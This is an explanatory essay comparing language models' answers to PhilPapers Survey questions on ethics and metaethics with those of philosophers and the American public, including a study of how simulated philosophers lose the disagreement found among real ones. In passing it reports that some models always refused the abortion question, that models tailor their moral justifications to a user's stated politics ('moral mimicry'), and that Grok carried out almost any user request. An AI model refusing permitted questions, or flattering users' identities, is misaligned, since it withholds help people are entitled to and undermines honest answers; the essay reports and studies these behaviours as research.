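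All five models in the January 2025 comparison chose moral realism, the philosophers' leading answer. Newer models appear less uniform in informal polls by the AI company Opper, in which six models vote, read one another's arguments and vote again. Claude Opus 4.6 called moral facts "objective features of reality" in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* on moral realism. The panel split in Opper's *Is there such a thing as objective morality?*, where Gemini 3.5 Flash voted yes and a Claude Opus model argued that facts alone never imply an obligation. The two Claude answers may differ because of the questions' wording, but they may also come from different versions of the model.

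More detailed options show a difference that a choice between realism and anti-realism hides. Opper's *Which of the following meta-ethical positions is strongest?* used the five positions from one of the additional PhilPapers questions. Three models chose constructivism, the view that moral truths exist but depend on what rational agents would accept or on how they reason. Two chose naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are part of the natural world, and one chose expressivism, the view that moral claims mainly express attitudes. No model chose non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are real but not part of the natural world, or error theory, the view that ordinary moral claims are all false.

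Among philosophers, naturalist realism was the most common position (32%), followed by non-naturalism (27%), which no model chose, and constructivism (21%), the models' most common choice. Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism counts as realism, so a model that chose constructivism could consistently answer either "realism" or "anti-realism" to the simpler question. Six votes after a debate are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to read too much into a model's agreement that moral facts exist.

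Neither philosophers nor the models have a majority answer on normative ethics. Virtue ethics has a narrow lead among philosophers, and two of the five models chose it in January 2025. The other three chose consequentialism, deontology and a combination of the two, one each. A model's answer can also change within a single conversation. Kimi K2.5 initially argued for consequentialism in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* on the three theories, then switched to virtue ethics after receiving the other models' objections.

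A model's stated theory may not predict how it judges cases. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of studies that give models psychological tests, concludes that models generally show a consequentialist and harm-averse moral profile. GPT-4o called itself a virtue ethicist in January 2025 but justified pushing the man off the footbridge by the need to minimise harm. DeepSeek-R1 endorsed deontology but would divert the trolley. Its positions are easier to reconcile than GPT-4o's, since many deontologists allow diverting a threat but forbid using a person as a means. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that calls such gaps between abstract principles and concrete judgements "moral hypocrisy". A simpler explanation is that naming a theory and judging a case are separate tasks, which a model can learn from different kinds of text.

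### The experience machine, well-being and moral principles

Agreement is most consistent on the experience machine. The four models in the table refused to enter it, as did 77% of philosophers, and all six models in Opper's *Should you plug into the Experience Machine?* voted no.

The agreement is more informative because Opper's question differs from the one philosophers answered. PhilPapers asks whether one would enter the machine, and a person could decline out of duty to their family while believing that life inside would be better for them. Opper asked whether to plug in for the sake of one's own well-being, so a "no" implies that a life can feel perfect and still go less well than a real one. GPT-5.5 gave that reason, saying that well-being requires more than pleasant experiences.

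The models' refusals are the only evidence here on the survey's separate question about well-being. The 2022 and 2025 comparisons did not include that question, because PhilPapers asked it only as one of the 60 additional questions. Among philosophers, 53% favoured an objective list theory, on which things such as knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. The refusals show that the models reject hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, which few philosophers hold. They don't show that the models accept an objective list theory, because they are also consistent with the desire theory, on which a life goes well when a person gets what they want. Someone who wants to write a real book has not got what they want if they only seem to have written one.

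No model answer is available for the survey's question about moral principles. The survey asked whether morality consists of general principles (54% of philosophers) or whether what matters varies too much from case to case for principles to capture it (34%). Models praised sensitivity to context when they defended virtue ethics in Opper's debate, but that does not show that they belong in the second group, because a person can believe in general principles and still think that applying them takes judgement.

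### Training data that includes the survey

The first objection to these comparisons is that the models' training data may include the survey results. Bourget and Chalmers published the 2020 results years before developers trained the current models, and other writers have repeated them widely. The LessWrong post on correlations, for example, repeats the number of philosophers who hold particular combinations of views. The blogger Richard Carrier answered the 2020 survey question by question. A model trained on such pages could choose moral realism because its training data often included the statement that most philosophers accept it.

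Copying the published survey results can't explain all of the models' answers. A model that repeated the leading answer would not one-box in Newcomb's problem, and it would not differ from philosophers in the ways Freeborn found. The models' near-unanimity is more consistent with copying. If several models learned that internalism leads by 41% to 39%, they might all answer "internalism" even though philosophers are almost evenly split.

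Commentary on the survey is a less obvious source of contamination. Outside the survey, much of the text that answers the PhilPapers questions one by one comes from bloggers and forum users. LessWrong readers, for example, polled themselves on the 2009 questions to compare their views with philosophers'. A model given the same terse list of questions may answer as those writers did. Part of the "Bayesian rationalist" resemblance could then come from the questionnaire, and might disappear if a researcher raised the same issues in other words.

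A contamination check would need several parts, because no single test would be conclusive. The researcher could first ask a model for the survey's exact percentages. Philosophers were quite inaccurate when Bourget and Chalmers asked them to guess the 2009 results, so a model that comes within a percentage point or two on many questions has almost certainly learned the figures. Such accuracy wouldn't show that the figures affect the model's answers. To test for that effect, the researcher could tell the model, falsely, that a new survey had found most philosophers to be anti-realists, and check whether its own answer changed.

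Next, the researcher would rewrite each question without its familiar labels. Instead of offering "moral realism or moral anti-realism", the researcher might describe a society that approves of torture and ask whether torture would still be wrong there, and what would make it wrong. A second group of philosophers would need to answer the rewritten questions, because new wording can change people's answers too.

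The best test would use unpublished questions. The researcher would write perhaps 50, collect answers from a few hundred philosophers, and question the models before releasing the results. If a model gave the leading answer on 80% of the PhilPapers questions and 78% of the new ones, its exposure to the survey would seem to have made little difference. A drop to 55% would suggest that much of the agreement came from memory, provided that philosophers were about as divided on the new questions as on the old ones. Where developers publish their training data, researchers could also train one small model on data that includes pages mentioning the survey and another on the same data without those pages, then compare the two.

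Even a model that passed all of these tests would have learned its philosophy from what philosophers wrote, as philosophy students do. But the tests can rule out the possibility that the model has learned the survey's results and has no position of its own to report.

### Answers that belong to a role

Freeborn also warns against calling the stances he found beliefs, because models often adopt a persona that the prompt suggests, may contradict themselves and can change their answers under pressure in conversation. He thinks training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) may explain these stances.

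A list of 100 questions in the vocabulary of academic philosophy suggests a persona even if the prompt names none. Few people other than philosophers would have an answer to "Moral motivation: internalism or externalism?" A model that answers it may be writing what a well-read analytic philosopher would write. If so, its agreement with the survey would show how well it imitates the profession, and it might answer an ordinary user's question differently. The review of psychological tests describes a similar political effect that the researcher Gabriel Simmons called "moral mimicry". In his experiments, models gave moral justifications that suited whichever political identity the prompt mentioned.

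Pressure in conversation affects some models far more than others. *Do language models have consistent moral views?*, a small test published on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged three models' answers to moral dilemmas with counterarguments. A Mistral model never changed its answer. A Llama model reversed its position on one case after an argument based on dignity, and a Qwen model changed its answers the most, usually in response to the stronger and better structured arguments. A philosopher can reasonably change position in response to a good argument, so this result alone doesn't show that Qwen's first answers were meaningless. But it does mean that a survey records only a model's initial position.

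Freeborn still thinks the surveys are informative about the stances models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them. This defence is strongest for questions users might ask, such as whether morality is objective, and weaker for the technical questions that make up most of the survey.

### One answer from each model

The third objection is that unanimity on a popular answer is poor evidence that models disagree less than philosophers do. The January 2025 post gives one answer per model, and five models that agree may seem more united than a profession in which 62% are realists. But among philosophers who take a side on that question, about 70% are realists, so five picked at random would all be realists about 17% of the time. Six random philosophers would all refuse the experience machine about 39% of the time.

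Agreement is better evidence on a question that divides philosophers evenly. Four random philosophers with a view on moral motivation would all give the same answer only about one time in eight. Freeborn's finding is stronger than any single example because it covers a whole survey, and chance would rarely produce agreement on many divided questions. However, the models' answers are not independent, because their training text overlaps.

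A single answer also doesn't show how firmly a model holds it. The Stochastic Parrot's *I Asked 25 Models Their Ethics* (2026) describes a test in which models stated their philosophical commitments and then made twelve forced ethical choices. Near-unanimous answers stayed the same when the letters assigned to the options changed. When the site repeated the questions, the answers that had looked weakest in the first run were the least stable. The site is machine-run, and it gives the number of models as 25 in the headline and 22 in the summary, so its figures need checking. The pattern is plausible, though, because Huang and others found in more careful work that models' answers vary most where the models have little preference.

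If this holds for PhilPapers questions, a single run is most reliable on the experience machine question, where models and philosophers largely agree, and least reliable on a question such as normative ethics, where the same model might name a different theory if asked again.

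## Contested moral questions: models, the public and philosophers side by side

In the PhilPapers Survey of October and November 2020, philosophers gave moral judgments on five subjects: eating animals, capital punishment, abortion, human genetic engineering, and the trolley problem with its footbridge variant. The table compares their answers with those of American adults and language models. The public's figures come from Gallup's telephone poll of 1–17 May 2026, in which about 750 people judged whether each item was "morally acceptable or morally wrong".

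The models' figures are much weaker evidence than either survey's. Those on eating animals come from Qualia Garden, which counts each of 39 old and new models once. The rest come from informal votes on Opper's website, with one vote per model and as few as four models on a panel. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| PhilPapers question | Philosophers, 2020 | American adults, 2026 | Models |
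|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it permissible to eat animals and/or animal products in ordinary circumstances?" | Omnivorism 48%, vegetarianism 26%, veganism 18%, other 10% (about 1,760 people) | – | Same options: 44%, 5%, 13%, 38% (39 models) |
| "Capital punishment: permissible or impermissible?" | Permissible 18%, impermissible 75%, other 7% (about 1,120) | "The death penalty": acceptable 52%, wrong 39% | "Death penalty yes or no": no, 4 of 4 |
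| Abortion, "first trimester, no special circumstances" | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13%, other 5% (about 1,120) | "Abortion": acceptable 49%, wrong 41%, depends 8% | "Is abortion ethical": yes, 3 of 4 |
| Trolley: "five straight ahead, one on side track, turn requires switching, what ought one do?" | Switch 63%, don't switch 13%, other 23% (1,736) | – | "Do you pull the lever?": yes, 50 of 50 |
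| Footbridge: whether one ought to push a man off a bridge to save five people on the track | Push 22%, don't push 56%, other 22% (1,740) | – | "Should you push the stranger?": no, 4 of 6 |
| Human genetic engineering: permissible or impermissible? | Permissible 64%, impermissible 19%, other 16% (about 1,060) | – | – |

### Eating animals

Academic philosophers are almost evenly split over eating meat. In the PhilPapers Survey, 847 respondents (48%) accepted or leaned towards omnivorism, while the two positions that rule out eating animals drew 791 answers (about 45%) between them. Only 18% took the vegan position, which is the closest to what campaigners against animal farming believe. Few of the philosophers who accept meat can be doing so because they think animals feel nothing, since 89% of respondents to another question accepted that cats are conscious and 65% accepted that fish are.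 The disagreement among philosophers is mostly about what people owe to animals. Their eating habits may also differ from their stated views.

Majority practice is much less divided. People slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals and kill over 100 billion farmed fish a year, according to *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). Public opinion is harder to establish, because Gallup's list has no item on eating animals. Its nearest items are about other uses of animals and are not a safe guide to what Americans would say about meat. In 2026, 57% of Americans called buying and wearing fur acceptable and 38% called it wrong, while 45% accepted medical testing on animals and 48% called it wrong. More people objected to medical testing than to fur, even though fur is a luxury.

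The two attempts to ask many models the PhilPapers question about eating animals produced opposite results. The models Freeborn tested favoured vegetarianism or veganism, according to Northeastern University, while those Qualia Garden tested most often chose omnivorism.

The conflict remains even when vegetarianism and veganism are counted together, since they account for 7 of Qualia Garden's 39 models and omnivorism accounts for 17. The site records the remaining 15 as "other". If those 15 had to pick one of the three named positions, and 13 of them chose vegetarianism or veganism, the models as a group would reject omnivorism by 20 to 19. That is possible, since a model that hedges about meat may do so because it objects to farming. But nearly all of the 15 would have to lean the same way, so the "other" option probably isn't the whole explanation.

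The two sources also tested different models. Freeborn focused on frontier models, the most capable ones available, whereas Qualia Garden pools several generations. Models from different companies also disagree on this question, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 did in January 2025, so a sample with many models from one company could skew the result.

The wording of the prompt is a third possible cause. The phrase "in ordinary circumstances" is open to interpretation, and there is more reason to answer "no" if it means chicken from a factory farm than if it means chicken from a small farm with well-kept hens. Small additions to the prompt could push a model towards either reading, and asking it to answer as if it had opinions could also change the result.

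Anyone with access to the models could resolve the conflict cheaply by asking each one the question many times, with and without "other", and publishing the answers model by model. The existing results support the more modest claim that models often do not endorse eating meat. On Qualia Garden, 22 of the 39 models did not choose omnivorism. Just over half of the philosophers did not choose it either, so this does not make the models reformist.

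#### Models and people on the moral standing of animals

Jotautaitė and colleagues offer better evidence, although they asked different questions. They studied speciesism, or discrimination against a being because of its species. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,003 first-person remarks that take some use of animals for granted, such as praise for a soft new jacket made of pigskin, and three people checked them. Seventeen models then classified each remark as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as wrong.

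The models' verdicts depended on what the animal was used for. They condemned 49% of the remarks about fur, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat. The fur figure is somewhat higher than the 38% of Americans who call fur wrong, and the meat figure is well below the roughly 45% of philosophers who think eating animals is impermissible. Both comparisons are rough because nobody asked people to judge the remarks themselves. In one remark, the speaker praises goose liver and adds that they don't care how it is made. A model could condemn that indifference without objecting to eating geese. The models also had to choose between two labels, whereas philosophers could answer outside the three named positions, and one in ten did.

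Newer models were not consistently more critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30% of the remarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19% and Claude Sonnet 4 21%. Each new version of Google's Gemini condemned fewer than the last. Llama 3.3 had the highest rate, 53%, and was not among the newest models tested. These results are evidence against the idea that Freeborn found more vegetarian answers because he used more recent models, though the study included no models released after mid-2025, and later ones may differ.

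Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models three tests that psychologists had already used on Americans. They asked every item 50 times, and asked again whenever a model gave an invalid answer. The results of the three tests support different conclusions.

The first was a questionnaire called the Speciesism Scale, which measures agreement with general statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". Scores run from 1 (least speciesist) to 7 (most speciesist). The 1,122 Americans who had taken it averaged about 3.6. All seven models scored lower, from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick.

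The second test gave the opposite result. Two boats are sinking, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs, and the respondent can save only one. The models nearly always saved a single human, even when the other boat held 100 animals. They favoured humans more strongly than 224 American adults who had faced the same choices, and far more strongly than 249 children aged five to nine. This shows that a model can agree with general statements about animals without giving animals much weight when a human life is at stake. It isn't evidence that models approve of eating pigs, since a person who opposes factory farming could make the same choice.

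The third test may explain part of the difference. It describes a human and a chimpanzee dying of the same disease, with medicine for only one, and states how cognitively able each is. When their abilities were equal, 296 Americans still favoured the human, while every model chose the midpoint of the scale. When the chimpanzee was more able, five of the seven models favoured it. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' choices depend on cognitive ability rather than species, and that they save the human from the sinking boat because they treat humans as more able than dogs or pigs.

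Jotautaitė and colleagues' explanation fits all three tests, but the third gave the models little information besides species and ability. They acknowledge that a model might have relied just as heavily on some irrelevant difference if the description had drawn attention to it. They also assume that the questionnaires were in the models' training data, in which case the models may have learned which answers look enlightened.

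In a last experiment, four models continued phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals, without being asked for a moral judgment. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, they wrote an approving or neutral continuation 59% of the time on average, often with euphemisms. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception and objected to 71% of these prompts. The models objected or refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin.

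That contrast closely matches majority practice in Western countries. None of the philosophers' three positions distinguishes between pigs and dogs, and animal campaigners reject the distinction outright. Some of the refusals may result from safety training on violence against pets, but a user would get the conventional distinction either way.

On eating animals, models' responses match different groups depending on the task. There is fairly good evidence that their general attitudes are more favourable to animals than the American public's. In ordinary writing, the four models tested, all now old, followed majority practice. How models answer the question philosophers were asked is unsettled. None of this evidence suggests that models in general support the view that people should stop farming animals, and they rarely condemned remarks about meat, which is evidence against it.

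### Capital punishment

The models' position is clearest on the death penalty. All four models in Opper's *Death penalty yes or no*, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, voted against it. Among people who take a side, about 43% of Americans and 81% of philosophers reject it. Four people chosen at random from these Americans would all reject it about 3% of the time, compared with about 43% for four of the philosophers. This difference suggests that the models are closer to philosophers than to the public, but it exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the models are not independent of one another. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the death penalty "never justifiable" in Pourdavood's study.

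Most of the reasons given in Opper's debate concern capital punishment as states practise it. No appeal can undo a wrongful execution, executions have not been shown to deter murder better than life imprisonment, and courts impose the penalty unequally by race and income. On this argument, life imprisonment protects the public just as well and allows mistakes to be corrected. None of these points implies that execution is impermissible in principle.

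Most Americans in Pew's July survey accepted the points about wrongful executions and deterrence, yet two thirds favoured the death penalty. The models seem to differ from the public mainly over whether those facts are reason enough to oppose it. Someone who thinks justice requires execution for the worst murders can see the risk of error as a reason for more careful trials.

On this question, models' answers match those of philosophers, abolitionists and most of the liberal Democrats in Pew's survey, but not those of a narrow majority of the American public. The direction of the models' answers is about as certain as anything in this comparison, but its source is less certain because models might resemble any of the three groups that give the same answer.

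### First-trimester abortion

Philosophers are more accepting of abortion than any group in Gallup's published breakdown. In the PhilPapers Survey, 82% called it permissible, while 49% of American adults call it morally acceptable. Gallup's figure is 73% among Democrats, 68% among adults under 35, 62% among college graduates, 38% among people with no education beyond high school, and 18% among Republicans.

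Part of the gap between philosophers and the public comes from the questions, since someone who accepts early abortions but not late ones might tell Gallup that abortion as a whole is wrong. Gallup also asks about the law. In May 2026, 33% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all circumstances and 48% in some, including 32% of all adults who wanted it to be legal in only a few. The philosophers' question specifies that there are no special circumstances, so many in that 32% would probably answer "impermissible". A real difference of opinion would therefore remain if the wording were the same, though it might be smaller than 33 points.

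Three of four models answered yes in Opper's poll *Is abortion ethical*. GPT-5.5 based its vote on a pregnant person's bodily autonomy and the burdens of a forced pregnancy, but added that this doesn't make every abortion decision simple or morally weightless. All six models in Opper's *Should abortion be legal?* also voted yes. In a third poll, on how late in pregnancy the law should allow abortion, Kimi K2.5 first argued for the seventh month, but the models converged on the sixth, which is still well after the first trimester.

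These votes are weaker evidence than the unanimous ones on the death penalty. Among four random Americans with a view on whether abortion is acceptable, at least three would say it is nearly 40% of the time. Six random Americans would all favour legal abortion in at least some circumstances about 28% of the time. The third poll is stronger evidence, because allowing abortion up to six months is much more permissive than allowing it in a few circumstances. In the World Values Survey comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models also rated abortion as more justifiable than most of the world's public does.

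Before 2021, Gallup never found more Americans calling abortion acceptable than calling it wrong. In 2009, 36% called it acceptable and 56% called it wrong. Acceptance peaked at 54% in 2024 and has since fallen to 49%. Models learned from a great deal of text written before 2021, so their acceptance of abortion is unlikely to simply reflect average American opinion over those years.

On abortion, models most likely agree with philosophers, as do most graduates and most Democrats. They express this view less openly than their votes suggest, since some models in Haslett's study always refused the abortion question and Claude Sonnet 4 seldom gave users a clear instruction on such matters. "Reformist" has no settled meaning here because campaigners on each side consider the other's preferred law a grave wrong.

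### The trolley and the footbridge

All 50 models in Opper's *A runaway trolley is speeding down a track toward five people* would pull the lever. The prompt forbade neutral or evasive answers, which accounts for some of this unanimity. In one of Himmelreich's tests, which had no such rule, GPT-4o usually avoided a clear answer.

Nearly a quarter of philosophers did not choose between switching the trolley and leaving it on course. According to PhilPapers' *Trolley problem*, 8% were undecided, 6% thought there was no fact of the matter, 5% found the question too unclear to answer, and about 2% had an alternative view. Among those who did choose, 83% would switch the trolley, which is the fair figure to compare with Opper's 50 models. The models side with this large majority, but unlike the philosophers, they do not include a sixth who disagree.

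Models are less united about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. In Opper's *In the 'Fat Man' variation of the Trolley Problem*, four of six models would not push him. Grok 4.3 explained that pushing would use an innocent person as a means to an end. In PhilPapers' *Footbridge*, 72% of the philosophers who chose an answer would not push. Overall, 9% were undecided, and the reasons for not choosing were much the same as in the trolley case. Six models are too few to show whether models are more or less willing to push than philosophers are. Himmelreich's larger tests suggest that models are less willing when the question is "Should I?", though one of his models nearly always approved of pushing when he asked whether it was permissible.

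Gallup's list has no trolley cases, so the evidence on ordinary people comes from experiments. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) review studies in which people, like the philosophers and the models, judge it worse to push someone than to pull a lever. They also made the broadest comparison of models with people on such cases, asking three OpenAI models whether to intervene in 41 dilemmas, usually by sacrificing fewer people to save more. The models chose to intervene in 64% of replies, and people in 52%. The two newer models, GPT-4 and o3-mini, did so more often than GPT-3.5.

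The gap may be larger than 12 points for current models. GPT-3.5 supplied 60% of the replies and often declined to decide, and Engel and colleagues counted every such reply as a decision not to intervene. The human data and the statistical test make the gap less certain. Part of the human data came from a website of deliberately absurd trolley problems, whose visitors are not a sample of any population. The test overstates the certainty of the result, because its reported degrees of freedom imply that each dilemma's single human figure was counted about 500 times, once for every model reply, although the study has only 41 dilemmas to compare.

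The disagreement over individual dilemmas is more striking than the difference in averages. Engel and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how often models and people intervene in each dilemma, which suggests that models do not respond to the details of a case as people do. A model can therefore agree with people about the two famous cases, which its training text discusses at length, and disagree with them about unfamiliar ones.

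Engel and colleagues call this pattern a utilitarian bias, a tendency to judge acts by the number of lives saved. To test how easily it could be changed, they told the models to treat human dignity as absolute and never to weigh one life against others. The instruction had little effect on GPT-4, but o3-mini followed it.

Calling models utilitarian in general would go too far. Willingness to switch the trolley doesn't show that someone is a utilitarian, since 63% of philosophers would do it but only 31% favour consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The footbridge case separates the theories better, and most models refuse to sacrifice the one person in it. Models that agree about switching the trolley can still differ widely over honesty and rules at work. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady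 with 100 dilemmas that are closer to everyday life. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Across the test, Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost anything users asked for.

The evidence that models agree with philosophers is strong for the switch case and moderate for the footbridge case. Ordinary people seem to rank the two cases in the same order, so agreeing with philosophers here doesn't necessarily mean disagreeing with the public. Majority practice and reformist opinion aren't relevant to these cases because the emergencies are imaginary.

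### Human genetic engineering

Nearly two thirds of philosophers call human genetic engineering permissible, but the question doesn't specify its purpose. A respondent might approve of removing a gene that causes a fatal childhood disease but object to selecting for height, and both count as genetic engineering. The 16% of philosophers who gave some other answer may include many who wanted to make that distinction.

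Gallup's nearest items to genetic engineering are medical research using stem cells from human embryos, which 59% of Americans accepted in May 2026, and cloning humans, which 9% accepted. Public acceptance of genetic engineering could fall anywhere between those figures, depending on whether people thought of it as medicine or as manufacturing a child.

There is no comparable published result for models on genetic engineering. Freeborn may have asked them about it, since his findings include an answer to another of the survey's 60 additional questions, but Northeastern University's account does not mention the topic. A useful test would ask models and people the same three questions, one each on treating disease, preventing it in future generations and enhancing healthy children.

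### Whether one pattern fits all five

The simplest hypothesis is that models follow educated liberal opinion. It correctly predicts their positions on capital punishment and abortion. It also fits some of the evidence on animals, since Gallup found Republicans 23 points more likely than Democrats to accept fur and eight points more likely to accept medical testing on animals. Models that score low on the Speciesism Scale and condemn fur more often than meat hold views that would be unremarkable among liberal graduates, most of whom presumably eat meat.

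The hypothesis makes no prediction about the trolley cases, because none of the polls here breaks down answers to them by party or education. It also doesn't obviously explain why models choose to save one human over 100 dogs more reliably than American adults do.

A rival hypothesis is that models give the most common answer among philosophers, and it fits more of the table. Philosophers' most common answers are to reject capital punishment, permit early abortion, switch the trolley and not push the man, and most of the models tested agree on each. Philosophers' most common answer on meat is omnivorism, so if Qualia Garden is right about models, the hypothesis holds for every question that philosophers have answered. If Freeborn is right, it fails on meat, and the educated liberal hypothesis probably does too. The disagreement between these two sources therefore matters more than their quality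 might suggest.

The hypothesis that models side with moral reformers fits the evidence less well than either of the other two. Models agree with abolitionists about executions, but so do philosophers and liberals, so that agreement doesn't favor the reformist hypothesis. Of the subjects covered here, reformers disagree with both groups only on the treatment of farm animals, and on that subject models mostly decline to condemn what most people do.

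The two leading hypotheses are hard to tell apart with these questions, because philosophers and liberal graduates fall on the same side wherever both have answered. A pollster could separate them by asking a large sample of graduates the PhilPapers questions on meat, genetic engineering and the trolley cases, and recording their politics. If 80% of liberal graduates accepted eating meat, for example, a set of models that almost always accepted it would be closer to the graduates than to philosophers, while a set that split as evenly as philosophers do would be closer to the philosophers.

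## Whether models keep the disagreement found among people

On most of the contested questions above, models gave similar answers, even where a large minority of philosophers or of the public disagrees. Loss of disagreement means that models' answers vary less than those of the people they are compared with, which can happen even when the average answers match.

Suppose ten philosophers rate the claim that abortion is permissible from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Their average rating is 0.5 if five choose 0 and five choose 1, but also if all ten are undecided and choose 0.5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25 when they are divided and 0 when they are all undecided.

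### Simulating 277 philosophers

*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce the disagreement among professional philosophers. Shi and Haupt collected the PhilPeople profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to PhilPapers questions. From each profile they wrote a description of the philosopher's university, PhD, specialisms and interests, without the philosopher's name or opinions. They told each model that it was this philosopher and asked it all 100 questions, with answers such as "accept", "lean towards" and "reject".

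They tested six models and a version of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, that they had trained further on philosophers' answers. They coded every answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) in steps of 0.25. In the table, the strongest link is the highest correlation between a view and a feature of the philosophers' profiles, such as a specialism.

| Source of answers | Average variance per question | Strongest link | Variation in first six components |
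|---|---|---|---|
| 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 0.028 | 0.71 | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 29% |

Every model's answers varied less than the philosophers' did. The philosophers' variance of 0.062 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25, or one step on the scale, while the models' standard deviations were between 0.16 and 0.21. Shi and Haupt describe the human variance as 1.4 to 2.4 times higher, but because variance squares the distances, the philosophers' standard deviation was only 1.2 to 1.5 times the models'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 10 of the 100 questions, and the original Llama model did so on 7.

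### Stereotypes about specialists

The models also exaggerated how strongly philosophers' specialisms correlate with their views. Shi and Haupt report that the strongest correlation in the full PhilPapers Survey was 0.29, between specialising in metaphysics and "heavyweight realism" about what exists. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is essentially a living organism.

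Comparing 0.93 with 0.29 overstates the difference, because the highest of thousands of correlations tends to be larger in a small sample. A fairer comparison for 0.93 is 0.57, the strongest correlation among the 277 philosophers themselves. The 0.29 figure also looks too low, because the gap of about 60 points between philosophers of religion and others on theism implies a higher correlation unless philosophers of religion were less than about 4% of respondents. The models' exaggeration is concentrated in a minority of correlations, since the average correlation was no stronger in the models than in the sample.

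Part of this result follows from the method. The total variance in a group's answers is the variance between subgroups plus the average variance within them. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, so each model gave only its most likely answer for each profile. That removes most of the variance within subgroups, even if the model's probabilities exactly match the distribution of answers in the profession.

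On eating animals, for example, 41% of applied ethicists accepted omnivorism, compared with 55% of other philosophers. Suppose a model had to predict whether each philosopher accepts omnivorism, given only these percentages and whether the philosopher is an applied ethicist. The most accurate prediction would be "no" for every applied ethicist and "yes" for everyone else. The best possible predictions about individuals would therefore widen the gap between the groups from 14 points to 100 and remove all disagreement within each group.

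Best guesses can't explain all of the errors. Philosophers of biology in the sample were slightly more likely than others to hold the psychological view of personal identity, by 4 points, whereas the models that showed an effect made them 66 points less likely to hold it. The sample had fewer than five such specialists, but Shi and Haupt found no significant effect in the full survey either. The models seem to have matched the word "biology" to "biological". Similarly, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly linked specialising in logic to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic.

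The models exaggerated other links that do exist among philosophers. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, compared with 69 points in the models' answers. Philosophers of religion are unusually likely to be theists, and GPT-5.1's answers reproduced this link, but with a correlation of 0.88, well above any in the human sample.

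### The structure of disagreement, and the largest errors

Philosophers' views on different questions are connected, and Shi and Haupt compared these connections using principal component analysis, which finds combinations of questions whose answers vary together. The first component is the combination on which respondents differ most, and each later component is the one on which they differ most among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If every philosopher's views followed from their place on one left–right scale, the first component would account for nearly all the variation. Among the 277 philosophers, it accounted for only 7.5%, and the first six components together accounted for 22%.

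The first six components accounted for 28% to 34% of the variation in the models' answers, so the simulated philosophers disagreed along somewhat fewer dimensions than the real ones. The real philosophers' first component combined questions from several fields, including logic, possible worlds and whether uploading a mind would preserve the person, whereas GPT-4o's and Claude's mostly grouped questions about the mind. Across all the components, the correlation between the models' weights and the philosophers' was between −0.02 and 0.08, which is almost no resemblance.

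That mismatch is uncertain because 81% of the human answers are missing. If the missing answers were spread evenly, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. The overlap would be larger if a few philosophers answered most of the questions. The finding about variance is more reliable because it doesn't depend on pairs of questions. But philosophers may have skipped questions on which they had no firm view, which would make the profession look more divided than it is.

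The models predicted individual philosophers' views least accurately on religion and fairly badly on applied ethics. The root mean square error was 0.37 for philosophy of religion, 0.27 for applied ethics and 0.19 for philosophy of science. Capital punishment, with an error of 0.40, was among the five least predictable of the 100 questions. Shi and Haupt suggest that models do well where the profession agrees and badly where personal conviction matters more than training.

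Much of this error would remain even if a model gave every philosopher the exact human average. The philosophers' variance on arguments for theism was 0.17, so the typical error would still be 0.41, only slightly below the models' 0.45. The ranking of subjects therefore mainly shows where philosophers differ from one another in ways their profiles don't reveal.

Two other limits apply to the whole study. About 74% of the sample was North American, compared with 50% in the full survey, and people who keep an active PhilPeople profile may be unusual in other ways. Between 30% and 64% of the models' answers are also missing, although the paper calls the missing model data "minimal".

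### The effect of fine-tuning on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt also tried to fix the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 answers from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. They paired each real answer with its opposite, such as "accept" with "reject", and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other.

The training moved the model's pattern of strong and weak correlations between questions 60% closer to the philosophers' pattern, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. But it made the amount of variation in the answers less like the philosophers'. The average variance fell by a third, and the trained model gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 15 questions. Answers on whether abortion is permissible became much less varied, though answers on environmental ethics became more varied.

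The improvement is also limited. A model can have the right number of strong correlations but have them between the wrong questions, and the trained model's correlations for particular pairs of questions were still not much like the philosophers'. Shi and Haupt suggest that the training dataset may have been too small, or that the method teaches a model one "correct" position instead of a range. They tried the method on only one small model, and a different method might avoid the trade-off.

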